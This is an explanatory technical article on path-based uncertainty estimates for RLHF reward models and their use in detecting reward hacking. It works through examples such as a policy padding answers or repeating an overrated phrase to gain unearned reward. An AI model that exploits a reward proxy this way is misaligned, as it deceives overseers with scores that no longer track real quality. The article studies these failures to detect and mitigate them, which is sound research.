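# Path-based uncertainty estimates for reward models and the detection of policy exploitation

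## Reward models, policies and two kinds of path

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of another system, usually a language model, in place of a human judge. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements, then train the other system, called the policy, to produce behaviour that scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The score is only a proxy for the quality people care about. Where the proxy is wrong, training can raise the score without improving the behaviour, or while making it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the reward model.

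One response is to estimate how reliable each score is. Such an estimate can follow a path, which is either the successive steps of a single run or the successive versions of the policy during training. "Path-based" describes what these methods have in common and is not the name of a standard technique. The idea appears in papers under headings such as pessimism, uncertainty penalties or planning.

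### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so each training example for a reward model usually consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two language models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer.

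The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward. An answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred over another with the same reward, a 73 per cent chance if its reward is one point higher, and an 88 per cent chance if it is two points higher. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In practice, they take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that returns a single number.

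Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices, so the data cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which two answers have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, because the first cancels. The computed uncertainty about the first answer's reward can then grow without limit, while the uncertainty about the gap between the two answers stays small. An error bar on a reward therefore needs a reference point, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data.

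Training the policy comes next. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer a probability, and training shifts those probabilities towards answers with high scores. Left to itself this can go badly wrong, so developers add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which reward training started. The objective is

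$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\tau$ setting the strength of the penalty. The policy that solves this exactly has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, an answer that the reward model overrates by one point gains a factor of $e^5$, about 148, over an equally good answer with a correct score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers fit the reward model on the reference policy's answers, but its accuracy matters most on the answers that this exponential weighting favours. Ordinary measures of regression error do not reflect that difference.

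Training algorithms approximate the exact solution. The most common one in early systems, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, scores them and makes a small update. A training run therefore produces a series of policies.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of path

Suppose that ten raters compare two answers and six prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the reward gap at 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.65, so even the sign is uncertain. If a thousand raters compare them and six hundred prefer the first, the estimated gap is still 0.41, but the standard error shrinks to about 0.065. The additional labels reduced epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. The 60-to-40 split among the raters is aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels would not reduce.

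A reward model that predicts a 60 per cent chance that the first answer is preferred gives the same output in both situations, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes an extra measurement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the epistemic part from disagreement among several networks trained for the same task, and the aleatoric part from the spread of several human ratings of the same action. Aleatoric spread can arise because some raters are careless or because careful raters want different things. One common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for carelessness by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability factor for each rater. A rater with a factor near zero chooses almost at random.

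A third source of error, the limits of human judgement, fits neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric kind. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists it alongside the reward model's own failures to generalise. Raters who cannot spot a subtle bug will approve it every time. Because their labels agree and may be plentiful, neither uncertainty estimate rises. More labels of the same sort only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

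The first kind of path on which these quantities can vary is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, or of text steps, in one run of a policy. An example from driving shows the shape of the calculation. In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024), a planner predicts the next states of the car and gives the plan the score

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T_p} \big(\tilde r_{t+j} - \lambda\, \tilde u_{t+j}\big)$$

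where $\tilde r$ is the average reward over several randomised passes through the reward network, $\tilde u$ is the uncertainty, based on the variance over those passes, and $\lambda$ sets the price of being unsure. The aleatoric part of $\tilde u$ is a fixed constant in this set-up, so what steers the car away from unfamiliar situations is the epistemic part. *UBP2* (2026), which concerns planning from human preferences, also gives each trajectory a single score, and combines in it the predicted reward, the value of the end state and the epistemic uncertainty of the reward, value and dynamics models.

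The second kind is the training path, the succession of policies from the reference policy to the fully optimised one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes $\pi^1$ for the policy whose answers the raters compared and $\pi^i$ for the current one. Developers fit the reward model on answers from $\pi^1$ but apply it to answers from $\pi^i$, which drifts further from $\pi^1$ with each update. According to the paper's analysis, collecting more comparisons of $\pi^1$'s answers does not generally make the fitted reward model converge to the one that suits $\pi^i$. The paper proposes refitting the reward model during training, with the comparisons weighted to reflect what the current policy would write.

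The two kinds of path are connected because every policy on the training path produces its own trajectories. An uncertainty estimate along a trajectory can identify a doubtful step within one answer, such as step seven of a proof, even if the policy has not changed. Estimates along the training path instead track whether the policy's typical answers have moved further from the reward model's data, for example over the last thousand updates.

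### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the two answers as the human rater did. If those comparisons resemble the training data, high accuracy means that the reward model works well on answers like the reference policy's, but not necessarily on answers from a policy trained against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference in the reward model's performance on these two kinds of answers.

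A small invented example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose that, for one prompt, 999 of every 1,000 answers from a reference policy are ordinary. Their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all exactly right. The remaining answer is flawed and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 2. This reward model ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs of the policy's answers correctly, and its mean squared error is 0.004. Yet best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, selects a flawed answer whenever the sample contains one.

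| Answers sampled ($n$) | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average true reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Using a KL penalty instead of sampling gives similar results. The exact solution to the penalised objective puts 1.7 per cent of its probability on flawed answers at $\tau = 0.5$, 43 per cent at $\tau = 0.2$ and 99.5 per cent at $\tau = 0.1$.

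One might suspect that a cleverer way of choosing would avoid the trouble. There is a limit to how much it can help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples answers from the reference policy and looks at their scores and probabilities. They compare it with a better policy, and they measure by a number $C$, the coverage coefficient, how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the reference policy does. For any such method they prove that there is a true reward and a reward model, with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference policy, for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

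$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A $C$ of 1,000 fits a policy that always gives answers the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. With that value and the 0.004 from the example, the shortfall is half a point on a scale where ordinary answers run from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how a particular reward model will behave, and it applies whether or not a method uses uncertainty. It does show that a small average error alone can't guarantee good results.

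More data of the same kind does not necessarily help either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the first and second actions, and the last is between the second and third. There is about a 27 per cent chance that the rater in the last comparison picks the worse action. The fitted reward model then ranks the first action above the fourth, which is the best, and a policy that follows the model loses at least one point of reward. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, even though the estimation error, weighted by what the comparisons cover, shrinks steadily.

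An uncertainty estimate is also useful here, because the comparison data reveal the thinly covered direction before anyone knows the true rewards. When Zhu and colleagues replace each estimate with the lowest reward compatible with the data, the loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This result requires knowing the right features in advance and a reward that is linear in them, and neither condition holds for a large neural network.

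The pattern also appears in language models. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models that write out their judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, reached comparable accuracy on three benchmarks (Qwen3-14B scored 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2). Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but scores on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. One pair of reward models cannot show how common this is, but in this case benchmark accuracy did not predict the difference between the resulting policies.

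*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of those three benchmarks, reaches a milder conclusion. Its scores strongly predicted how well a reward model works in best-of-$n$ sampling, but were less predictive for training, where high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient. A likely reason is that best-of-$n$ sampling with a modest $n$ still draws every candidate from the original policy. During training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, and benchmark answers mostly come from elsewhere.

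A serious counterargument is that an error may be so rare that training never reaches it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. An answer's effect on the update is scaled by its probability, so an answer that the policy hardly ever gives hardly affects training. They prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on sufficiently improbable answers, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy up to a given time. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Its condition is also demanding, because the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as training goes on.

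The lower rows of the table and the figures for small $\tau$ describe the policies that optimizing the proxy leads toward, but an actual run may stop well before reaching them. Which errors do damage depends on which ones lie along the training path, and a single accuracy figure measured at the start of that path cannot identify them.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrongly scored, exploited

Discussions of reward uncertainty often run together four properties that a point on a path can have.

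An answer or step is *unfamiliar*, or out of distribution, if it is unlike the reward model's training data. Checking this requires the data and a measure of similarity. An answer or step is *uncertain* if the data don't determine its reward or if the raters' labels vary. It is *wrongly scored* if the proxy reward differs from the true reward. Checking this requires the true reward or a good substitute for it.

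*Exploited*, by contrast, describes a change in the policy, which has gained proxy reward through the proxy's errors without a matching gain in true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a stricter criterion from Laidlaw and co-authors. By this criterion, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the invented example, sampling 1,000 answers lowers the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.37. At 100 samples the average is still well above 0.50, although nearly one in ten chosen answers is already flawed. A good deal of exploitation can therefore occur before the stricter criterion is met.

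The properties come apart in ordinary cases.

| Case | Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Wrongly scored | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel but correct proof | Yes | Usually, epistemic | Perhaps, too low | No |
| A padded answer, confidently overrated | Not at first | No | Yes, too high | Yes, once the policy pads more |
| A familiar question on which raters disagree | No | Yes, aleatoric | Depends on whose judgement counts | Not by itself |
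| Gibberish with a high score | Yes | Depends on the estimate | Yes, too high | Only if the policy produces it |

A good epistemic estimate will flag a novel proof even if it is correct, because the reward model has seen nothing like it. Any method that penalises uncertainty will therefore push the policy back towards familiar arguments. Shang and colleagues show that an answer whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average generally attracts no probability, which makes most underrating errors harmless. The exception is an answer that deserves the highest reward, and a correct proof of a hard theorem may well be one. The harm from underrating such a proof is harder to notice than the harm from overrating one, because the policy never learns to write the proof and no exploitation of the reward model takes place.

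Raters often prefer longer answers because they often contain more. A reward model can learn to use length itself to predict preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* describes, and then reward padding. The data contain many long answers, so these are familiar inputs, and separately trained reward models may all learn the same shortcut and give similarly inflated scores. The uncertainty estimate then stays low while the policy fills its answers with repetition. Further along the training path, the answers may become longer than any in the data and therefore unfamiliar, but by then the policy has been receiving unearned reward for some time.

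On a political question, the reward model may have thousands of labels and predict the split among raters almost perfectly. Its epistemic uncertainty is then low, but its aleatoric uncertainty is high. We can't say whether the score is wrong until someone decides what it should represent. Liu and colleagues list the options as an average over everyone, the view of a subgroup, a separate score for each person, or some robust compromise. A score that is right as an average can be systematically wrong for a minority of raters. A method that penalises total uncertainty, without separating the two kinds, will steer the policy away from contested questions, even when the reward model predicts the split among raters accurately.

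Gibberish is the case where one would most expect uncertainty to help, and there is some direct evidence. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an openly available reward model on human comparisons of summaries. They inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, with increasing probability, in the prompts, the responses or both. Accuracy fell in every condition, and fell further when the damage was in the responses. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than expected, so the reward model's judgments depended rather little on the prompt.

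The reward model's confidence fell along with its accuracy on heavily scrambled responses, and the two matched better than they did on clean text. With lightly scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident, and its calibration was worst in this mildly unfamiliar range. A policy early in its training path also differs only mildly from the reference policy, so the reward model may be overconfident there too. This is uncertain because Pikus and colleagues tested a single reward model and do not claim that random words represent every kind of shift.

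Random gibberish also differs from gibberish that reached the top of a ranking. The second kind has gone through a filter that keeps only high scores, and the filter can disable the detector. Pikus and colleagues detect unfamiliar pairs with the energy score,

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)}\big)$$

where a higher value marks a pair as less like the training data. It worked better the more heavily they scrambled the text. But the formula contains nothing except the two rewards, and a very high reward makes the result very low. A nonsense answer that the reward model loves will therefore pass as familiar. There is a further difficulty in that the energy score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined from one prompt to the next. Detectors that look at the text, or at the network's internal features, do not share this particular weakness.

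High-scoring gibberish may do no damage if the starting policy is unlikely enough to produce it. The result of Shang and colleagues applies directly here, because policy-gradient training may never sample the gibberish, even though its score is badly wrong. Best-of-$n$ with a very large $n$ offers less protection.

An uncertainty estimate measures only one of the four properties: how far the data leave the reward undetermined, or how much the raters disagree, under the assumptions of the method that produced it. High epistemic uncertainty is fair evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Concluding that its score is wrong requires the further premise that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states explicitly as an assumption. The novel proof is compatible with that premise, since a bound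 allows the error to be small. The padded answer violates it, because its error is large and its uncertainty is close to zero. No estimate at a single point can establish exploitation, which requires two policies on the training path, the change in proxy reward between them, and an independent check on whether the true reward also rose.

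## From uncertainty at each step to uncertainty about a whole trajectory

A policy collects reward over a whole trajectory, so training depends on the uncertainty of the total reward. Many methods estimate the uncertainty of each step and then combine the estimates. The right way to combine them depends on whether the errors at different steps are correlated. Over 100 steps with errors of equal size, the standard deviation of the total is ten times larger if the errors are perfectly correlated than if they are independent.

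### How step errors add up

Suppose a reward model scores each of $H$ steps, and let $e_h$ be its error at step $h$, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The variance of the total is the average of $(e_1 + \dots + e_H)^2$. Multiplying out the square gives one term $e_h^2$ for each step and two copies of $e_h e_k$ for each pair of steps, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h\Big) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^2 + 2\sum_{h<k} \operatorname{Cov}(e_h, e_k)$$

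The covariance of two errors is the average of their product. It is positive if the errors tend to have the same sign, zero if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to cancel.

If a trajectory has 100 steps and the error at each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total error depends on how the errors are correlated. If they are independent, their variances of 0.01 add up to 1, so the standard deviation of the total is also 1. If they are identical, each of the 4,950 pairs of steps adds another 0.02 to the variance, which brings it to 100 and the standard deviation to 10. Because there are so many more pairs than steps, even weak correlations matter. A correlation of 0.1 between every two steps raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3.

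Suppose a reward model overrates a stock phrase by 0.1, and a policy learns to use the phrase in each of its 100 steps. The same weights score the phrase each time, so the errors are nearly identical and add up to about 10 points of excess reward. If the standard deviation at each step is also 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 10, and subtracting it cancels the excess. A method that treats the steps as independent calculates a standard deviation of only 1, so subtracting it leaves about 9 points of excess reward.

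A larger penalty only postpones the problem, because the unearned reward grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, while the penalty grows with the square root of that number. Even a penalty of three standard deviations is smaller than the unearned reward after nine repetitions.

A simple way to include the covariances is to draw several reward functions that are all compatible with the data, add up each one's rewards along the whole trajectory, and only then measure how much the totals differ. If one function gives 0.4 at every step and another gives 0.6, the standard deviation at each step is 0.1. Over 100 steps, the totals are 40 and 60, and their standard deviation is 10. In practice, the members of an ensemble can stand in for the reward functions.

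The driving planner in *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* takes the variance of the reward over its randomised passes at each predicted state, then adds up the variances. This leaves out the covariances between states, even though successive states of a moving car are similar and the errors in their rewards are probably closely related. If each pass kept its random weights fixed along the whole plan, the planner could sum the rewards within each pass and then take the variance of the sums, which would include the covariances with little extra computation.

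Assuming independence can also make the total look too uncertain. Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice between actions $a$ and $b$ at each. Let $x$ be the advantage of $a$ over $b$ at the first step and $y$ its advantage at the second. If raters only compare the run $aa$ with the run $bb$, their choices determine $x + y$ but not $x$ or $y$ alone. Any overestimate of $x$ then comes with an equal underestimate of $y$, so $x$ and $y$ are each very uncertain even though their sum is well known. If the raters compare $ab$ with $ba$ instead, they determine $x - y$. The two errors then have the same sign, and more labels of this kind won't show whether $aa$ is better than $bb$. The sign of the covariance therefore depends on which trajectories the raters compared.

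### Trajectory uncertainty when the reward is linear

If the reward is linear in known features, all of this fits into one formula. Each step has a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and its reward is $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\theta$ is a vector of weights to be learned. The features of a trajectory are the sum over its steps,

$$\Phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \phi(s_h, a_h)$$

and its total reward is $\theta^\top \Phi(\tau)$. Zhu and colleagues describe what $n$ comparisons of trajectories $\tau_i$ and $\tau_i'$ cover by the matrix

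$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\Phi(\tau_i) - \Phi(\tau_i')\big)\big(\Phi(\tau_i) - \Phi(\tau_i')\big)^\top$$

This is a covariance of features in the data, not of errors. It is large in directions in which the compared trajectories often differed. The uncertainty about a trajectory's reward is proportional to the length of its feature vector under the inverse of this matrix:

$$\|\Phi(\tau)\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}} = \sqrt{\Phi(\tau)^\top \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \Phi(\tau)}$$

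The factor of proportionality shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the number of features.

If we write $\Phi$ as a sum, the expression under the root becomes a double sum of terms $\phi_h^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} \phi_k$. The terms with $h = k$ are the step variances, and the others are the covariances between steps, which account for related errors. A step that occurs 100 times contributes 100 times its features, so the length of its contribution is also 100 times as great. The formula captures the full uncertainty of a repeated phrase because it adds up the features before measuring the length of the sum.

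Comparison data do not determine the zero of the reward scale, so the estimate must instead measure uncertainty about the trained policy's advantage over some reference policy. This requires subtracting the reference policy's average features before computing the uncertainty.

Suppose two weights have precisions (inverse variances) of 100 and 1 given the data, so their standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The reference policy has average features (5, 1) and the trained policy has (6, 6). The difference is (1, 5), so the standard deviation of the advantage is $\sqrt{1^2/100 + 5^2/1} \approx 5.0$. Using the trained policy's features alone, without subtracting the reference policy's, would give $\sqrt{6^2/100 + 6^2/1} \approx 6.0$.

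| Policy | Average features | Standard deviation without subtraction | Standard deviation of the advantage over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (5, 1) | 1.1 | 0 |
| Trained | (6, 6) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Much more of the first feature | (16, 1) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| None of the second feature | (5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The policy at (16, 1) has moved about twice as far from the reference as the one at (6, 6), but its advantage is far less uncertain because the comparisons cover the direction it moved in. Distance from the reference policy is a poor substitute for uncertainty when the data cover some directions much better than others.

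The last row shows that the subtraction can change which policy wins. Suppose the estimated weight of the second feature is 0.5 and the penalty is one standard deviation. Dropping the feature lowers the estimated reward by 0.5. Without subtraction, it also lowers the penalty from 1.12 to 0.50, so the policy scores slightly higher than the reference even though its estimated reward is lower. With subtraction, the policy scores 1.5 lower than the reference. An unsubtracted penalty pulls a policy towards behaviour whose features are all zero, and whoever designed the features chose where zero lies.

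If the two trajectories in every comparison have the same number of steps, a constant added to the reward of each step cancels, so the data cannot determine it. The constant no longer cancels when the policy produces longer trajectories than the reference. In the linear model, length corresponds to a feature that equals 1 at every step, and the comparisons give that feature a precision of zero. A correct uncertainty estimate is therefore very high for any policy that changes the length of its trajectories, while an estimate that adds up error bars for single steps may not be unusually high.

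### Choosing a policy by its worst plausible reward

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, which relies on the lowest reward compatible with the data, first fits the weights $\hat\theta$ in the usual way. It then considers all weight vectors within a certain distance of $\hat\theta$, measured so that poorly covered directions get more room. Finding the worst of these for a given policy has an exact solution:

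$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\Phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta - f \, \|\bar\Phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1}}$$

Here $\bar\Phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $v$ is the reference vector, $f$ sets the size of the plausible region, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The method picks the policy with the highest $\hat J$. In the example above, with $f = 1$ and estimated weights of 0.5 and 1, the penalty reduces the estimated advantage of the policy at (6, 6) from 5.5 to 0.5. It reduces the estimated advantage of a policy at (9, 1) only from 2 to 1.6, so the method picks the policy at (9, 1).

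Pessimism guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $f$ times the length of the *best* policy's features relative to $v$. If that length doubles, the same guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons. The comparisons therefore have to cover what a good policy does, but not every bad policy that might look attractive, because the penalty guards against choosing those.

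Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove the restriction to linear rewards. Their algorithm keeps every reward function in a chosen class that explains the raters' choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across these functions. The reference is usually a policy that produced some of the compared trajectories. The chosen policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as that reference, because a policy's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function.

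To compete with a better target policy, the algorithm needs a finite coverage coefficient. This is the largest value, over all reward functions $r$ in the class, of

$$\frac{\text{error of } r \text{ in the target's average advantage over the reference}}{\text{root-mean-square error of } r \text{ in the reward gaps of the compared pairs}}$$

If the coefficient is 3, a reward function that is typically wrong by 0.1 on the compared pairs misestimates the target's advantage by at most 0.3.

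Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories requires stronger coverage than learning from single steps. Standard theory for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset often requires only that each action the target policy takes in a state be reasonably common in the data. But even if each of the target's actions is only twice as frequent as in the data, a complete 20-step trajectory can be $2^{20}$, about a million, times as frequent. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some problems with good coverage of every step, no algorithm learns a good policy from any number of comparisons, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. In the two-step task, for example, when raters compare only $ab$ with $ba$, action $a$ appears in half of the trajectories at each step, but the data provide no information about the value of $aa$.

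Long trajectories bring another difficulty because their total rewards can differ widely. When one trajectory is far better than the other, raters nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. The bound accounts for this with a factor that equals $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$ for the Bradley-Terry model, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 5 when $R$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $R$ is 10, and the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with the square of the factor. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a guarantee for one step can become too weak to be useful when rewards accumulate over many steps.

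Zhan and colleagues show that when raters compare single actions instead of whole trajectories, the data need only cover pairs of states and actions. This requires a stronger assumption about the raters, who must judge each action by the total reward it would lead to if the policy acted optimally afterwards. The best action must also usually be better than the others by a clear margin.

The guarantees for whole-trajectory comparisons also assume that the true reward belongs to the chosen class of functions. If it doesn't, all the functions that pass the test may be wrong in the same way, and even the most pessimistic of them can still be too optimistic. Finding the best policy under the worst-case reward function is also computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) avoids constructing the set of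 plausible functions by setting up a game between the policy and an adversarial model. It reports results comparable to those of the best existing methods on continuous control tasks, but its theory still requires coverage of whole trajectories.

### Passing variance back along a trajectory

A policy's future is usually a branching set of trajectories. The ordinary Bellman equation handles this for rewards: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of whatever comes next. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give an equation of the same form for variance:

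$$u_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[u_{h+1}(s',a')\big]$$

The current step adds the local uncertainty $\nu_h$, and the expectation is over the next states and actions. The calculation works backwards from the last step. At each point, $u$ is an upper bound on the variance of the expected total reward from there on, given the data so far.

Local uncertainty has a part for the reward and a part for the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state. The dynamics part is zero when the dynamics are known. They are known in text generation, because the next state is the text so far plus whatever the policy has just written. In text generation, $u$ is therefore the sum of the reward variances, averaged over the policy's possible continuations.

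The equation passes back variances, not standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. One leads to a single random reward with variance $\sigma^2$, and the other to a chain of $H$ independent rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2/H$. After equally many trials, both totals are equally uncertain, and the equation gives them the same value. Adding standard deviations instead makes the chain look $\sqrt{H}$ times as uncertain. In their experiment, the chain had ten steps and was the worse choice. An agent that added standard deviations and explored by favoring uncertain actions took much longer to settle on the better one.

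Adding standard deviations would have given the right answer for the repeated phrase, because the error is the same each time the phrase appears. The chain's rewards, by contrast, are independent by construction.

The uncertainty equation cannot represent that second case because it contains no covariance between the current step and later ones. For uncertain dynamics, it assumes that the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent and that no state occurs twice in a run (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*). Uncertain rewards require the same independence, which a neural reward model violates because all its scores depend on shared weights. In the example of 100 identical errors, the equation gives a variance of 1 when the true variance is 100, so its "upper bound" is far too low.

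One can satisfy the ban on repeated states by treating each visit to a state as a new state labelled with the time. This works for the dynamics of a simple task. But if the reward does not depend on the time, all the labelled copies have the same unknown reward, so their errors are identical and independence fails whenever a trajectory repeats a state.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be loose. Luis and colleagues derive an equation whose solution equals the true variance, by subtracting ordinary randomness that earlier versions count as ignorance. In a small example, an earlier equation gives 21.3, about 36 per cent above the true variance of 15.7. Their main theory assumes the reward is known, so the variance in this example comes entirely from uncertain dynamics.

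For larger tasks, they approximated the uncertainty with an ensemble. Each member had its own model of the dynamics and rewards, and its own value function, trained on trajectories simulated with that model. The local uncertainty from the theory was often around 0.001, even where the value functions disagreed strongly, so they used the disagreement among the value functions instead. Each value function already sums its own model's rewards over future steps, so the disagreement includes covariances that the equation leaves out.

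In a gridworld of seven rooms, where states do recur, using this disagreement directly gave larger uncertainty estimates than the equations did, and the agent needed more episodes to learn. Larger estimates hinder exploration because the agent keeps returning to places it already understands. For a pessimistic policy, an estimate that is too small is more harmful than one that is too large.

### Sum, mean or maximum

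Sometimes only the standard deviations of individual steps are available, and one has to combine them into a single number without knowing the correlations between steps. Different methods of combining them give very different results for the same trajectory.

| Trajectory | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Root of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 99 steps at 0.1, one at 3.0 | 12.9 | 0.13 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
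| 100 steps at 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 steps at 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The one step at 3.0 raises the mean only from 0.10 to 0.13. The mean is convenient for comparing trajectories of different lengths, but a policy can lower it by padding the trajectory with ordinary steps. Another 100 such steps would bring the mean of the second trajectory down to 0.11, although the policy would still receive the reward for the uncertain step.

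The maximum uncertainty across steps identifies the most doubtful step, but it ignores repetition. It is the same whether a policy uses a phrase that the reward model overrates once or a hundred times. Longer trajectories are also more likely to have a high maximum by chance, because they contain more noisy estimates.

If the step estimates are right, the sum of their standard deviations is the largest standard deviation the total could have, whatever the correlations between steps. The sum therefore never understates the uncertainty, but it penalizes long trajectories. For example, it rates 200 ordinary steps as more uncertain than 100 steps that include one with a standard deviation of 3.0. The square root of the summed squares is correct if the errors are independent, but too small if the same error repeats across steps.

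If the reward of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, the best uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of that total across several plausible reward functions. The maximum step uncertainty is a better guide when one bad step ruins the whole trajectory, as in a proof. The two measures respond to different faults, so it makes sense to record both.

### Penalties and cut-offs in simulated trajectories

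Much of the practical experience with uncertainty along trajectories comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of how its actions affect its environment and trains on trajectories simulated with that model. A policy can exploit such a model, much as it can a reward model, by finding actions whose consequences the model predicts too favourably.

MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward at every simulated step. The estimate concerns the dynamics, so a step incurs a large penalty when the next state is hard to predict, even if its reward is perfectly known. Later papers disagree about the kind of uncertainty involved. *UBP2* describes it as epistemic, while Luis and colleagues say that MOPO uses the largest aleatoric standard deviation predicted by any member of the ensemble at each step. The penalties add up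 along the trajectory, as they would for fully correlated errors.

Unlike MOPO, which subtracts uncertainty, *UBP2* adds bonuses for reward, dynamics and value uncertainty to its trajectory score. These bonuses are meant to lead the planner to trajectories worth showing to a rater. Only the reward bonus uses a measure designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. The other two use plain disagreement, which also contains noise. When the budget for comparisons runs out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

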